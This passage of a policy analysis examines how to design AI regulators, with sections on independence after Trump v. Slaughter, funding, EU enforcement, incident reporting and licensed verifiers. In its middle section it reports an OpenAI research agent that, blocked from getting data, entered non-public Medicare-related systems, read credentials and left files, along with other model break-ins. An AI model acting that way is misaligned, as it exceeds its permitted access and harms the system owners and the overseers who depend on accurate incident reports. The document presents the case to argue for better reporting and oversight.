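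When federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether the federal or the state law protects people more. Suppose the federal law requires reports of all serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state requires them within 24 hours but only when someone has died. If a judge compares the two laws as a whole, the judge might rule that federal law overrides the state's because the state's covers fewer incidents. If the judge compares them duty by duty, the 24-hour deadline could remain in force alongside the federal one. Congress should require the duty-by-duty comparison in the statute and say who makes it, since a state has little reason to write a stricter rule if it cannot tell for years whether the rule is valid.

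Congress could also limit the number of state experiments without ending them. Under the Clean Air Act, only California may seek a federal waiver to set its own emission standards for new cars. Other states may adopt California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement helped to spread cleaner cars, but it depends on federal support, and in 2025 Congress and the president cancelled several of California's waivers. An AI law could let one or two states set stricter rules for developers, provided they publish what the rules cost and what they uncover.

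## Building a regulator that is competent and independent

The FRONTIER Act would delegate most of its technical decisions to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the July text creates that office in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special authority to hire engineers, and lets it charge very few fees. The Under Secretary would have to find staff before starting on the regulations due within 180 days. The June draft gave similar duties to an existing centre in the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year for three years and authority to pay experts above the normal government scale.

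A regulator without engineers has to believe what companies tell it, and one with good engineers can still fail if a minister or president can silence them. Some remedies for one problem make the other worse. Engineers who come from AI companies know the models but may own shares in their old employers or hope to return to them. An office close to the head of government has influence but may find it harder to publish bad news.

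### One agency, existing regulators or a shared technical body

A flaw in a frontier model reaches every hospital, bank and ministry that uses it, so it makes sense for one agency to look for such flaws. A single agency would also bring scarce engineers together and give the public one place to complain. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. But AI can harm people in very different ways, so an agency that oversaw every use would need to understand heart scans, mortgage lending and police work, or keep consulting the regulators that already do.

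The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the nearest working example. It supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them, while national authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some duties overlap. For example, both enforce the EU's 2 December 2026 ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

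A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September would create a more powerful agency, a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and the most advanced development would pause until the department had written its rules. Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company, which is an advantage when nobody can predict how a model will behave. But the department would have to hire the staff to judge applications, and a president who disliked a particular company could hold up its approvals. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and a Republican president could veto it in the next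 one.

Leaving AI to existing regulators requires no new institution. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. It can do this because it already knows how to judge whether a device misses tumours, however the device works inside. This approach fails when a danger falls outside every sector. For example, no medical or financial regulator is responsible for a model that escapes from a test environment. Staffing is also a problem, because twenty regulators that each need AI engineers will compete for the same few people.

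A central technical body can serve all of them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for this purpose in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute's research would inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation. In an older example from American insurance, each state regulates its own insurers, and the states share data, technical staff and model laws through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which the president does not control. The weakness of such bodies is that their staff can find a danger but have no power to stop it.

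A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would widen that gap. It would write the Commerce Department's AI centre into law, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) makes testing voluntary and gives the centre no power to make or enforce rules. The amendment also bars federal, state and local governments from using information that a company has given the centre to regulate that company's related activities. Companies would probably share more with this protection, but a regulator could learn of a dangerous flaw and be unable to act on it. A narrower clause could bar officials from using the information to punish past breaches but let them use it to stop a continuing danger.

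The three arrangements suit different parts of the problem. One regulator can supervise the few companies that train frontier models, sector regulators can supervise how hospitals and banks use those models, and both can draw on the same engineers. If AI progress slows, the legislature can shrink the frontier regulator.

### Whom the regulator answers to

Putting a regulator inside a minister's department makes it clear who is responsible. The minister can settle disputes quickly, find money and answer for mistakes in parliament. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a minister's department and has no statute of its own, and it has become one of the most respected testing bodies in the world.

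The American centre has a similar position and has fared much worse. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April the department hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His successor resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

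Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a similar account from The Information that three senior officials would move there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then, President Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

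Some people welcome the move because it could bring the centre more attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the move treats model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in secret (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Being closer to the president may well help the centre influence decisions about releasing models. Ending publication is much harder to defend, because outsiders now cannot tell whether the centre found nothing wrong or found something and kept quiet.

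A commission is more independent of the government of the day because several members with fixed terms vote on decisions, and ministers can dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has a board of this kind, so it can investigate a company that ministers are trying to attract. Critics say commissions are slow and voters cannot remove a commissioner who makes bad decisions.

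A regulator can also answer to the legislature. The UK's Electoral Commission, which can fine political parties, gets its budget through a committee chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons. This arrangement protects it from ministers, who are party politicians with an interest in its decisions. The same argument applies to AI when the government is a large customer of the companies it regulates. In a parliamentary system, though, the government usually controls the majority. In 2022, despite the Electoral Commission's objections, Parliament let ministers issue a statement of priorities that the commission must take into account.

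### What *Trump v. Slaughter* removed

American law no longer allows a fully independent AI commission. Since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. A president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

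On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and penalises them, and the majority counted all of this as executive power. The Constitution gives that power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. The dissenting justices listed other agencies that would lose their protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is probably the closest American model for a frontier AI regulator.

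The democratic argument for the majority's view is that voters choose the president, so they have less control over an official whom the president cannot dismiss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that Congress had limited removals for 140 years, and voters elect Congress too. For AI, the dissent's position is better policy, because the president buys AI for the military and promotes the industry abroad. But Congress has to design a regulator under the law as it now stands.

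### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her case continues. The president had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority held that "cause" for dismissing a governor must mean unfitness for the job, not a wish for a more agreeable replacement. She was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. The president may try again if he follows a proper procedure.

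The Court ruled differently on the Federal Reserve largely because of history. Congress set up the First and Second Banks of the United States, in 1791 and 1816, to operate independently of the president, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. The majority reasoned that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

An AI regulator could make a similar practical argument. A president who wants low interest rates before an election might also want a popular AI model released before one, regardless of its test results. But AI regulation has no founding-era precedent, and a body that licensed and fined developers would exercise powers the Court called executive in *Slaughter*. Courts would probably strike down a statute that protected its members from dismissal.

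Including such protection anyway could expose the regulator's decisions to legal challenge. Paul Weiss expects companies to challenge agencies' past decisions by arguing that an agency with an unlawful structure could not validly make them. If Congress still wants to test whether courts will allow the protection, the statute should say that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes it down.

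Commissions remain lawful, and they still require several people to vote and explain themselves in public. But a president who can dismiss members at will can now leave too few to hold a valid vote, which is why the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025. An AI statute should let the remaining members, or a named career official, keep receiving reports and renewing licences until the president fills the seats.

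Justice Neil Gorsuch also asked whether Congress would have delegated so much to these agencies if it had known that presidents would control them, and suggested that courts might reconsider how much Congress may delegate. That possibility gives drafters another reason to write clear limits into an AI law.

### What Congress can still protect

Congress can put experts in its own branch. Only Congress, not the president, can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. However, in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. A congressional AI office could therefore test models, if companies cooperated or the law required them to, and report its findings, but it could not suspend a model or fine a developer.

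State regulators answer to governors and state legislatures, so *Slaughter* does not apply to them, though Congress can preempt the laws they enforce. Courts are harder for a president to influence, and Congress can let states, companies or individuals sue under a federal AI law. But judges act only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm has happened.

Fixed funding helps less than its supporters hope. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, chosen by the president, declined to request the next instalment. A statute could make an AI regulator's funding automatic and require the agency to spend a minimum share of it on testing.

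A duty to publish would cost little and be fairly robust. Under H.R. 9363, the centre's director "may" publish evaluations but need not publish any. If the law required the agency to publish a report on each tested model within 60 days of the test, with sensitive details removed, a court could order it to comply. Congress could also require any official who overrules the technical staff to give the responsible committees written reasons. The president could still make the final decision but could not hide the staff's disagreement. The Supreme Court has not yet said whether *Slaughter* weakens the job protections of ordinary civil servants, so a law that relies on technical staff to speak freely may need to protect them in other ways too.

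### Graceful degradation

Engineers say a system "degrades gracefully" if it keeps working, though less well, when part of it fails. For example, a twin-engine aircraft can still land after losing one engine. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies this idea to government and argues that AI laws should not depend on a cooperative president. President Biden's order on AI safety did depend on one, and his successor cancelled it in his first week in office.

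The argument becomes stronger over twenty years. The United States will hold five presidential elections between 2027 and 2046. If each has a one in three chance of producing an administration that will not enforce the AI laws, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one such administration is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. With a one in ten chance each time, the probability is still about 41%.

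A president can also do more harm by misusing power over AI companies than by staying uninvolved. Asterisk reports that the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. An official with the power to license models could use that power to retaliate too. The stronger a regulator is, the more it matters who controls it, which is a reason not to place every power in one department.

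Asterisk's best example is a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court. Hostile officials could therefore delay the case, but they couldn't stop it by doing nothing. As Asterisk concedes, they could still issue a hasty, badly reasoned rejection before the deadline, but they would have to take a public position to do so.

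Asterisk also proposes that Congress fund technical help for state attorneys general and courts, run by the FTC and protected by statute. This plan has a serious weakness since *Slaughter*, because the president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will and choose people who would let the service decline. States could run it themselves, as they do with insurance, using a fixed grant from Congress, though Congress could still cut the grant.

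Dispersing authority slows government down, and Asterisk accepts that this would be true of a good administration too. A 180-day delay is tolerable for a worker who wants a job back but far too long when a model is attacking computer networks. Dispersal also makes oversight less coherent, because two state attorneys general and a federal agency may draw different conclusions from the same incident and leave a company unsure whose instructions to follow.

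These drawbacks apply mostly to decisions to act, and much less to gathering facts. Several bodies can hold the same test results without interfering with one another. Congress could therefore give copies of the evidence to a federal agency, the states and its own experts, while letting only one official issue urgent orders, under strict limits. If that official did nothing, the others would at least know, and could sue or change the law.

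### Resources and powers compared

The three main technical bodies differ greatly in money, staff and legal power.

| | United States: CAISSI | United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | European Union: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Very small; no permanent director since July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, of whom 71 work in the two enforcement units |
| Money | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | About £66 million a year; an additional £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
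| Legal footing | Set up by the Commerce Department, without its own statute | Set up by ministers, without its own statute | Commission decision of January 2024; powers from the AI Act |
| Powers over developers | Tests by agreement | Tests by agreement | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and seek fines |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American centre has received $10 million a year for three years. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year with overheads, that pays for 25 engineers and no computing. H.R. 9363 would raise the sum to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would have to do. It would be reasonable to fund testing at the $100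 million level now and review the funding after two years, since giving the centre too much money is easier to correct than missing a dangerous model.

Mint's *AI oversight* calls the British institute the best-funded body of its kind and puts the government's 2025 grant at £240 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports a further £120 million. The money pays for expertise and makes companies want to work with the institute, but the institute cannot compel them to give it access.

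The AI Office has the opposite problem. Its safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units are expected to gain about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of around 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has also been slow to fill the office's most important technical posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed an adviser.

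The EU AI Office both promotes and regulates AI, which raises another doubt about its independence. The European Commission lists units for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and for innovation alongside those that enforce the rules. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The EU could similarly put its enforcement staff under a separate head who has no targets for industry growth.

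### Pay, tours of duty and conflicts of interest

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in AI testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to do "tours of duty" in government, a few years each, before returning to industry. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay each of them up to the vice president's salary, roughly $290,000 a year. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of the centre's proposed budget. Leading AI companies would still pay these experts much more.

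Tours of duty work because many engineers will accept lower pay for a while to do something they think matters. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited this way. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Such people know where a company would hide a weakness. They also leave after a few years, so a regulator needs permanent staff alongside them, as a legislature does.

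A regulator's staff may hesitate to make trouble for an AI company if they expect to go back to it. The regulator can require them to sell their shares in AI developers, keep them off their former employer's cases for two years, and bar them from lobbying it after they leave. Longer bans are safer but discourage good applicants, especially because a year away from the newest models is a long time in this field. Even staff on short appointments should have to sell their shares, because an engineer's stake in a fast-growing company can be worth far more than a government salary.

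Institutions can have conflicts of interest too. The UK package that gave the AI Security Institute more money also includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but ministers who rely on such gifts may be less willing to confront the companies that make them. In September 2026 the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her second role gives the institute a direct route to ministers, but it also makes it harder for the institute to criticise a policy she has helped to shape.

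### Whether the industry should pay

Many regulators charge the companies they supervise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget this way, and banks and other financial firms pay for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Fees spare taxpayers the cost and let a regulator's budget grow with the industry. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind.

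Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose between federal regulators, and each regulator depended on fees from the lenders that chose it. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was slow to act on the bank's risky mortgages. The bank collapsed, and Congress later abolished the office. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would face the same temptation to be lenient, because developers would choose and pay them.

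The statute should therefore set the levy as a share of revenue, so that a company pays the same whether or not the regulator approves its models. The statute should not let companies negotiate the levy's terms. The Food and Drug Administration has to renegotiate its drug fees with the industry every five years, and the companies use the talks to seek faster decisions. A small public grant would also protect an AI regulator if one of its three or four main payers failed or moved abroad.

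### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce it, restrict the model, or remove the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe €900 million. By comparison, a US Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A single violation lasting a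 year would cost at most about $91 million.

The Commission used its powers within the month, sending formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August. Some requests covered safety and security, and others covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) links the timing to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the companies had to explain how they comply, and developers of the most capable models got extra questions. Misleading answers can lead to fines. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

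In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it need not rely on companies' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests and could consult a panel of 60 scientists. It adds that the requests did not mean that any company had broken the law.

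Four months is too short to judge the system, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has shown that it will fine American technology companies, since in July it fined Google €890 million under a different law. Recalling a model would be a much harder decision, because thousands of European businesses might lose a tool they use every day.

A larger gap, which Hadfield's register shares, concerns models that nobody in Europe can buy. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life, but they apply only to models placed on the European market. The AI Office would therefore probably have no authority over a model used only for research in an American laboratory.

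## Getting reliable information from AI companies

In June 2026 an OpenAI model that nobody outside the company could use broke into Australian government websites. The government found out twelve weeks later, when OpenAI told it. A law limited to models on the market would not have covered this one. Regulators and legislators depend on AI companies for most of what they know about frontier models, so legislation has to specify what companies must disclose and who checks those disclosures.

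### What an overseer needs to see

Officials most need to know about safety test results, incidents, models that a company uses only internally, and how far AI has automated AI research.

A company's most capable model is often one it has not released. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but would have to report publicly only when they deployed the model. Under Illinois's new frontier law, *Public Act 104-0538*, giving outsiders a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason to keep testers away. But officials could go three months without learning anything new about an unreleased model.

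Officials need to see failed safety tests as well as passed ones. A company could run twenty tests and publish only the three that went well without saying anything false. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report every assessment of catastrophic risk they carry out under their safety frameworks, although each company would write its own. Incident reports should include near misses, since an agent that enters a system and does no damage reveals the same weakness as one that destroys files.

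The automation of research is the hardest of the four to observe. The July text does not cover it directly, though Trahan's November outline would. Useful figures would include the share of research tasks that AI completes without help and how often staff reject its work. Companies guard such figures closely, as Anthropic did when it had METR redact its report.

### Five channels and their weak points

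| Channel | What it can reveal | Who controls the contents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Incidents and the company's own risk assessments | The company, which faces fines for breaking the rules | The company notices nothing, or reads the definition narrowly |
| Government testing | Dangerous abilities of a particular model | Officials, once they have access | Testers see one version at one moment |
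| Private auditors | Whether the company follows its rules | The auditor, within the access it gets | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Evaluators inside the company | Daily practice, including work on unreleased models | The evaluator, within the contract | The company restricts publication or ends the contract |
| Whistleblowers | Problems that managers hide | An individual employee | Nobody is willing to risk a career |

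These channels are more useful together. A manager who leaves an incident out of a report takes a bigger risk if an on-site evaluator might mention it. If three independent channels each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden problem, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice they are not independent, because auditors, evaluators and the company's own investigators all rely on the same computer logs. The law should therefore require companies to keep those logs, whichever channels it uses.

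### The Medicare breach as a timeline

OpenAI asked a model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble getting the data, it got into non-public parts of a system connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records.

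| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a publicly listed government address | 84 |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | About 100 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 110 |

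These dates come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, which gives only the month of discovery. The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review its training incidents, which is how it found the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

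Of the 84 days, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 to notice the breach and the remaining 10 to 40 to report it. Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they shorten only the time between noticing and reporting.

| If OpenAI learned of the breach on | Latest notice under a 72-hour rule | Days saved | Latest notice under a 15-day rule | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
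| 1 August | 4 August | 37 | 16 August | 25 |
| 31 August | 3 September | 7 | 15 September | None |

New York and Illinois have set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and California has set one of 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would start once a developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, which would make it hard for a company to wait, as OpenAI did, until its investigation was complete.

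But a reporting deadline helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. In Illinois, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the Medicare agent hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement but does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off. According to Crowell & Moring, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell lists loss of control over autonomous agents as reportable, which leaves less room for that argument. A better definition would cover any unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone was harmed.

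None of these American rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, either. Under the FRONTIER Act the report would go to an official in Washington, who might not pass it on. The organisation that the agent broke into needs to hear first, because it has to change its passwords and look for files the agent left behind.

To shorten the first delay, a law would have to require companies to search their logs, which is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 specialised processors, and that it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A company that never searched its logs would have saved that money and had nothing to report. If the law had required OpenAI to check each day's training logs within a week and report within 72 hours, Australia should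 have heard by 28 June, ten days after the breach, provided the check caught it.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours. One quick warning is weak evidence that the alarm is reliable, since a breach it missed would not have produced a warning.

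A broad duty to report could also give officials more trivial cases than they can review. They could ask companies to send the victim a few lines immediately, file a fuller report on anything serious, and list the rest monthly. An AI law could encourage prompt reporting by waiving fines for accidental break-ins reported on time and keeping them for late reports. American pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid punishment, so aviation officials hear of many mistakes that caused no accident.

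Someone then has to investigate the incident. The FRONTIER Act requires an incident report to give little more than the date, why the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally, unless the Under Secretary asks for more. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment of the largest developers but would have no power to subpoena evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after an air crash, and it publishes its findings. A similar board for AI could establish why an agent broke in, which a company may be slow to explain if it fears lawsuits.

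### What a legislature can demand of a company based abroad

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear in Sydney and sent Kwon. The inquiry had no practical way to compel a person who stayed abroad, the same problem that arose with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018. It got an apology and some useful admissions because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia and needs the government's goodwill.

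A parliament can turn that interest into law by requiring any company that sells AI services in the country to appoint a local representative who can receive legal orders, to keep its logs, and to tell local organisations when its systems have entered theirs without permission. These requirements should cover everything the company runs, including unreleased models, because an unreleased model opened the Medicare files. European privacy law already works similarly. It applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, requires many of them to appoint a representative there, and gives them 72 hours to report a data breach.

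Governments can also use their purchasing power. An Australian ministry could, without a new statute, refuse to buy from a developer that had not agreed to these terms.

Existing law does not cover the case well. Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but an operator cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The government was also considering whether the breach was illegal. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in.

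In October, the Australian government was considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI said it would welcome the requirement. Enforcing it against an uncooperative company would still be difficult. Australia could fine the company's local business, but its last resort would be to exclude the company's products, which would also hurt Australian users. The EU can threaten exclusion more credibly because its market is far larger. Smaller countries would do better to agree on one definition of an incident and one reporting form, so that a company gains little by ignoring any one country.

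### How licensed verification works

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to assess whether an AI developer manages its risks adequately. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2019 they proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to hire one. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the result. They can pay engineers market salaries and change a test without months of rulemaking. Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit, has promoted the version that appears in American bills.

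The FRONTIER Act would apply this approach to very large developers. To get a licence from the Under Secretary, a verifier would have to submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them current and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would also have to find the verifier independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it proved that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

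Each developer would choose its own licensed verifier. The bill does not specify who pays the verifier, but it requires the developer to "retain" one, which implies that the developer pays. For the separate yearly audit of large developers, the bill forbids any fee that depends on the result. It has no such rule for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Even a verifier on a fixed fee would have an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again.

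The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted documents and access to staff and systems on request. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier would have to disclose any important limit on its access. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

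The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits after a disaster. It would allow claims only for death or serious injury, and claimants would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that then caused $3 billion of property damage but injured nobody, the property owners could not sue the verifier. The argument for this immunity is that no firm could insure itself against such losses, so nobody would enter the business. Capping damages instead, at perhaps ten times the verifier's yearly fees, would address much of that concern and still make carelessness expensive.

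Losing a licence is then the main penalty, and a verifier will lose it only if someone detects its poor work. Regulatory markets are much better suited to risks that show up in regular statistics, such as car accidents, than to rare disasters. Suppose each client of a good verifier has a 0.1% chance of a disaster every year, and each client of a bad verifier has a 1% chance. With five clients over five years, the good verifier has a 98% chance of a clean record (0.999^25) and the bad one still has a 78% chance (0.99^25). The Under Secretary would therefore need engineers who could repeat some of the verifiers' tests, and the government would still have to pay for its own experts even with licensing.

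### State audit laws

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the first.

| | FRONTIER Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
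|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Who must hire a verifier or auditor | Very large developers | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Nobody |
| Who approves the verifier or auditor | The Under Secretary | Nobody; the law lists qualifications | A state agency |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer | The company that wants an assessment |
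| Who pays | Not stated; presumably the developer | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The assessed company may pay; the fee cannot depend on the result |
| What they judge | Whether risk management is adequate | Whether the developer complied with the law | The risks of an AI system |

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer did what the law requires, including following its own safety framework, but not whether that framework is adequate. A company that set itself weak limits and kept to them could therefore pass. The auditor may also have to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder to write an accurate report. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce, because accountants rarely understand AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit.

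*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as the first state framework for independent assessments. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have created a state commission on AI standards, but the final law does not. The main remaining incentive for a company to seek an assessment is legal. If someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, the court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. That may be useful to a developer with many customers, but assessments are voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide a model's dangers can decline one.

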